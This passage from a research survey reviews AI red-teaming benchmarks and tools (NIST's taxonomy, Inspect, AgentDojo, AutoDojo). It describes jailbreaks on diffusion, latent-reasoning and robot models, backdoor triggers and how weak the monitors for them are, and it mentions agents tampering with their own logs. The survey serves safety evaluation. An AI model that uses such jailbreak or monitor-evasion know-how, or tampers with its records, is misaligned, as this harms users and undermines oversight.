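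An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". By the later date, the term "adversarial example" will be more than 14 years old. The delay gives benchmark writers time to include agents, but the systems in use may have changed again by then.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has revised its guide to attacks more quickly. The January 2024 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, already covered direct and indirect prompt injection and warned that attacks on image classifiers do not carry over directly to language. But it had no section on agents or benchmarks.

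The March 2025 edition added both, and its authors now included staff from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The new benchmarks section lists AgentDojo, AgentHarm, HarmBench and PyRIT, among others. The edition also replaced the "abuse" category with "misuse", which covers attempts to get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

Each type of attack also has an identification number, which makes it easier to see where the attack applies. Evasion, which includes adversarial examples, appears only under predictive systems such as classifiers. Indirect prompt injection appears only under generative systems, where the same number is listed under three goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its output and stealing private data.

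NIST planned to update the guide every year. It can do this partly because the guide is voluntary, so revising it does not change anyone's legal duties. Companies need more stability from a law, but the EU could still update the benchmarks used with Article 15 without rewriting the article. Frequent revision does not guarantee full coverage. The guide is more than 100 pages long, but its section on the security of agents is two paragraphs.

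## How safety tools could be designed to outlast a change of paradigm

Nobody knows what kind of AI system will follow today's agents, so researchers cannot build tools for it yet. They can still design tools so that the parts likely to go out of date are easy to replace. They have also begun to test systems that work differently from the usual chat models and agents, which gives an early idea of which tools will last.

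### Software with replaceable parts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a free program for testing language models, in 2024. The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* divides a test into parts:

- The dataset holds the inputs, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver produces the output. It can be a single call to a model, a chain of prompts or a whole agent.
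- The scorer evaluates the output by matching text, asking an LLM judge or running the tester's own code.
- The sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run commands without touching the tester's machine.

A short piece of code called a task joins these parts. In one of UK AISI's examples, the dataset contains hacking puzzles, the solver is an agent with three attempts at each, and the scorer looks for the hidden flag. A tester can switch to another company's model by changing one setting, or to another agent by changing only the solver. UK AISI wrote its own sandbox plugins because it found the existing ones too limited. Some could run Python code securely but didn't give the agent access to files or the internet.

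Counterfit had replaceable parts too, but its attacks depended on a changed label. Inspect keeps the scorer separate, as PyRIT does.

The prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo offers a test of whether this design saves work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy from early 2025, connects the original code to Inspect. The institute also fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks, and added attacker goals that involve stealing large amounts of data. Most of the fixes and all of the new goals were later added to the original.

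A second version goes further by using Inspect to run the agent and its tool calls. It keeps the parts that are hardest to write, which are the tasks, the simulated software and the checks on the final state from Debenedetti and colleagues. It leaves out the example defences. Adding an optional terminal for running commands to the office setting took only two more user tasks, one more attacker goal and a sandbox.

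Not all the scores carried over to the Inspect version. With the same fixed attack message, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 47.7 percent in the original and 31.4 percent in the Inspect version, although GPT-4o completed 69 percent of ordinary tasks in both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rates were 7.3 and 8.5 percent, a difference that could be chance.

The two versions do not contain the same cases. In the original, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 300 of 629 cases. The Inspect version has about 950 cases, because its office setting has 14 attacker goals instead of 6, and 31.4 percent of 950 is also about 300. The extra cases could therefore explain the whole drop only if the attack almost never succeeded in them. Otherwise, the new agent software or the corrected tasks also had an effect. A developer who compared an undefended score from one version with a defended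 score from the other could wrongly attribute a 16-point difference to the defence.

This was also a move between two programs for testing agents, so it is only indirect evidence about a change of paradigm. Even when software is replaceable, someone still has to write the new attacks. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that about two in five attacks on agents came from attacks on the underlying language model, some of which the agent's software made stronger. About half of the attacks on agents existed only for agents.

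### One requirement, three tests

A second proposal is to state a safety requirement by its effect in the world. Take the requirement "a customer's records must not reach an outside address". It mentions no model, input or attack. To test it, a company can add invented customers to its database, so that their details should never appear outside. The tests for three kinds of system would look like this:

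| | Image classifier | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Labels scanned attachments, so that mail software can stop customer records | Answers customers' questions, with records in its prompt | Handles email for an employee who can open the records |
| Attacker | An employee smuggling out a record | A customer asking about somebody else | A stranger who emails the employee |
| What the attacker can change | The scan, as long as the details stay legible | Every message the customer sends | That one email |
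| One trial | One attachment | One conversation | One run, with all its tool calls |
| Where the tester looks | Attachments delivered outside | Replies to the customer | All email, uploads and web requests that left the company |
| Failure | An invented customer's details got out | An invented customer's details got out | An invented customer's details got out |

Only the last row stays the same. The requirement also gives the classifier test a better limit than a fixed change per pixel, because an employee can alter the scan as much as they like but gains nothing if no one can read it. In the agent test, a polite refusal after the file has gone out still counts as a failure.

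Searching for the exact text is not enough to check the last row, because an agent might translate, encode or paraphrase the details. The tester could instead give an LLM judge only the material that left the company and ask it questions about the invented customers. This relies on an LLM judge again, but for factual questions with known answers. The tester also has to keep the record of outgoing traffic where the agent cannot change it, since OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records.

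This approach has limits. One attacker goal in AgentDojo is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. If the attack succeeds, the only immediate effect is the wording of the agent's answer. Many harmful chat answers are similar, because the damage depends on what the reader does next. A simulated company also takes far more work to build than a list of prompts.

### Renewing the attacks

A benchmark can keep its tasks and replace its attacks. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, searches for attacks automatically. A newly published attack can be added as a starting example or as a short description of a style to try, without changing the search method. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier automated attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, giving each the same number of trials. Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4 percent of cases and the best of the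 others in 23.1 percent. Against a filter called DataFilter, the figures were 33.4 and 5.7 percent. Two of the four earlier attacks train an attacking model by reinforcement learning and might do much better with more trials.

Developers could also train an attacker alongside the model it attacks. Adversarial training did roughly this for image classifiers, but it required a lot of computation and mainly protected against the kind of attack used in training. A chat model trained against an attacker that writes single messages could likewise remain vulnerable to attacks spread over long conversations.

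Recurring competitions, such as Gray Swan's, bring in human ideas that an automated attacker may miss, but they require prize money and weeks of work. Because each round attracts different people, organisers could include one unchanged older model in every round to help show whether the attackers had improved or the new models had become weaker.

Private tests make it harder for developers to train on the answers, but outsiders can't use them. The American and British institutes never published the stronger attacks they developed for AgentDojo, so anyone who relies on the public Inspect version uses a much weaker attack.

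Outsiders also cannot check a private test for mistakes. A tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test in advance and the test itself after its last use, which proves that nobody altered it in between, but independent experts would still have to check its quality under a confidentiality agreement. A test is also hard to keep secret when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company receives every prompt.

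### Success as a curve over effort

A single attack success rate doesn't show how much effort the attack took. A curve can plot the share of test cases the attacker has beaten after one attempt, ten attempts, a hundred and so on.

Which of two systems is safer can depend on how many attempts a real attacker would get. Suppose each attempt against system A has an independent 1 percent chance of success, while system B fails at the first attempt in 20 percent of cases and never fails in the rest. After one attempt, A looks twenty times as safe as B. By the 23rd attempt, A is more likely than B to have failed. After 100 attempts, A has failed in 63 percent of cases and B still in only 20 percent.

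*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots a curve of this kind for models that solve maths problems. The researchers placed irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem, and counted the problem as solved only if the model answered correctly with every sentence. Much of the loss in accuracy came within the first few queries. The sentences came from a fixed list, so the curve describes an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

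Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of attack. A gradient search can try hundreds of thousands of texts without success, while a person may need only seconds to reword the request. Money or working time would put both on one scale, but prices change and people differ in skill, so testers should also report the raw counts. Long curves are expensive to produce, and they need a very accurate judge because false alarms accumulate with every attempt.

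### Deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark

Before releasing any scores, the people who run a benchmark could publish the conditions under which they will stop using it. Once the scores are out, developers will have a reason to defend or attack the benchmark depending on how well they did.

One condition for retiring a test could be that its attack hardly ever works on an undefended system. AgentDojo's fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and it succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases when Ma and colleagues tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence. A tester could retire the message for any model on which it succeeds less than, say, 5 percent of the time. Other conditions could be that a new attack does far better on the same tasks, or that the judge's verdicts on a new model's answers no longer match people's.

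Developers can also train on the tasks themselves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot models, describes a benchmark, LIBERO, that used nearly the same scenes for training and testing. Models scored above 90 percent, largely by memorising. LIBERO's successor, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, goals and positions. Models can memorise any fixed test, including one that states its requirement in terms of effects. A tester wants developers to train a model to protect customer records, rather than to recognise one simulated company.

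Retiring a benchmark interrupts its series of results. The people who run it can limit the damage by using the old and new versions together for a while, and they may need to replace only one part of the benchmark. The argument for publishing the conditions for retiring a benchmark is based on benchmarks that stayed in use too long, rather than on a trial of the idea.

### Diffusion language models

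An ordinary language model writes one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank.

Existing benchmarks worked on these models without changes, because HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT need only a request and an answer. Existing attacks worked less well. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared them with two attacks designed for diffusion models. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for three of the four models tested.

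| Attack | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream-Instruct | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 24.3% | 6.7% | 38.5% |
| AutoDAN | 11.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 43.6% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| DIJA (for diffusion models) | 60.0% | 60.5% | 47.3% |
| RMT-Jailbreak (for diffusion models) | 76.0% | 76.5% | 61.3% |

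These results support the objection that general tools are weaker than specialised ones. A tester with only the four older attacks would have concluded that Dream was very safe. On the other two models, AutoDAN did worse than asking directly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the specialised attacks need more control over how the model writes than a chat window usually gives.

One older idea did carry over with ordinary access. ReNeLLM, a jailbreak method, rewords a request and wraps it in a larger task. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the wrapping cut ReNeLLM's success rate on LLaDA from 63 to 9 percent on JailbreakBench, while wrapping alone succeeded 86 percent of the time. It also worked on 5 of 10 requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion, which the researchers had to test by hand. With so few requests, the true rate could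 be from about 19 to 81 percent.

According to He and colleagues, the way diffusion models write makes them safer. They assume that each step multiplies the chance of an unsafe answer by some factor below 1. If the factor were 0.9, 32 steps would reduce an initial chance of 80 percent to about 3 percent (0.8 × 0.9³²). The measured chance fell during most attacks, but hardly at all when the request was wrapped in a larger task. However, they counted a text as safe if it contained a refusal phrase, so an early draft may have counted as unsafe only because the model had not written the phrase yet. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found that diffusion models resisted existing attacks about as well as leading ordinary models, and attributed this to safety training.

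The problem of judging answers also carried over. He and colleagues report a success rate of 11 percent for ReNeLLM on Dream, while Gan and colleagues report 74 percent on the same benchmark. GPT-4o rated the answers' harmfulness at an average of 2.5 out of 5 in both studies, so much of the gap probably comes from the judges that decided what counted as a success.

### Models that reason without readable text

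Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. A latent reasoning model does some or all of its reasoning in lists of numbers that nobody can read.

Two tools from earlier paradigms worked very well on latent reasoning models. Chen and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient to find five tokens to place before each maths problem. On one set of problems, accuracy fell from 56 to 4 percent for CODI and from 41 to 25 percent for the ordinary model it was built from. For latent reasoning models that accept pictures, they used projected gradient descent to change each pixel value by at most 4/255. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 72 to 0.3 percent for LVR and from 42 to 9 percent for the ordinary model it was built from.

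The tests measured wrong answers, not harmful ones, so an attack's success was as clear to judge as it had been with image classifiers. The picture results also provide little evidence about latent reasoning itself. Replacing the hidden reasoning with zeros hardly changed accuracy, so the models were making little use of it.

There is much less direct evidence about safety. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) calls itself the first safety evaluation of these models. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, to respond to two secret triggers. The first caused harmful reasoning but left the answers harmless, and the second caused harmful answers only if the first was also present. A simple classifier used the model's internal values to detect whether the first trigger was active. It was right 89 percent of the time at the first step of hidden reasoning, but only 58 percent at the sixth,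 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A monitor with 89 percent accuracy would be hard to use if harmful reasoning were rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained harmful reasoning and the monitor were equally accurate on harmful and harmless runs, it would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 1,100 false alarms. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal activations, which outside testers often lack. A larger model that developed harmful reasoning without being deliberately trained to do so might have quite different activations.

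### Agents that keep learning

Some agents save notes on the tasks they finish and reread the relevant ones later. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on BrowserART, the set of 100 harmful browser tasks, before and after the agents did harmless web tasks. The success rate on the harmful tasks rose from 37 to 50 percent with GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is only six tasks, but all seven models in the study got worse on all three benchmarks.

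The notes themselves seem to be the cause. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 percent. The notes record how to get things done, which may make an agent more likely to act. Notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

An existing benchmark therefore worked, but a single result went out of date as the agent gained experience. In a simulated household, the researchers repeated the test every 20 steps and saw no recovery. Testers could also repeat tests after release and state which saved memory and model they tested. A developer also cannot assume that an update is safe because it makes the agent better at its job. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, draws this distinction between safety and performance.

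The models' weights never changed in this study, so it provides no evidence about models that keep retraining after release.

### Robots

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems: NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model they had full access to; a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that used GPT-4o as its planner; and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5 and took voice commands.

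RoboPAIR adapts to robots the chat attack PAIR, in which one model rewrites a request until another complies. PAIR tended to produce requests for information, such as a tutorial, when the attacker wanted an action. It also produced commands that the robot did not have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the available commands and adds a second judge to check that the robot can run the result. The loop of attacker, target and judge stayed the same. RoboPAIR makes at most ten attempts, since a robot cannot try hundreds of prompts at once, and its prompts are ordinary sentences that someone can say aloud. The gibberish prompts that greedy coordinate gradient produces would be hard to use on a robot that takes voice commands.

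RoboPAIR often had a 100% success rate, but so did several fixed attacks. The robots were so easy to jailbreak that the test could not show how much the adaptation had helped. The language models are also old, and the Dolphins test used only seven short video clips.

Newer robots often use a single model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Li and colleagues report that attacks from both earlier paradigms work on these models. Printed patches in view of the camera cut success on ordinary tasks by up to 100 percent, and text jailbreaks could produce any movement the robot was able to make. Defenses can also reuse existing data. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) adapted general jailbreak examples to detect attacks on robots, without training on any robot jailbreaks.

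Robots, too, can look safe because they are incapable. In one set of varied scenes, the average success rate of seven robot models on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.5 to 12.4 percent, depending on the task, so a robot that fails at a harmful task may simply lack the skill to do it.

Defences for robots also have to work quickly. A language model can check a robot about once a second, while a simple controller can check it about 100 times a second. An arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre between the language model's checks and a centimetre between the controller's. These controllers enforce rules about position, such as keeping the arm a set distance from a laptop. Such a rule specifies a physical result, so it can stay the same when the developer replaces the model. It cannot cover dangers that depend on what an object is, such as putting the wrong container on a hot stove. The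 HazardArena benchmark tests for these dangers with pairs of similar scenes that differ in risk.
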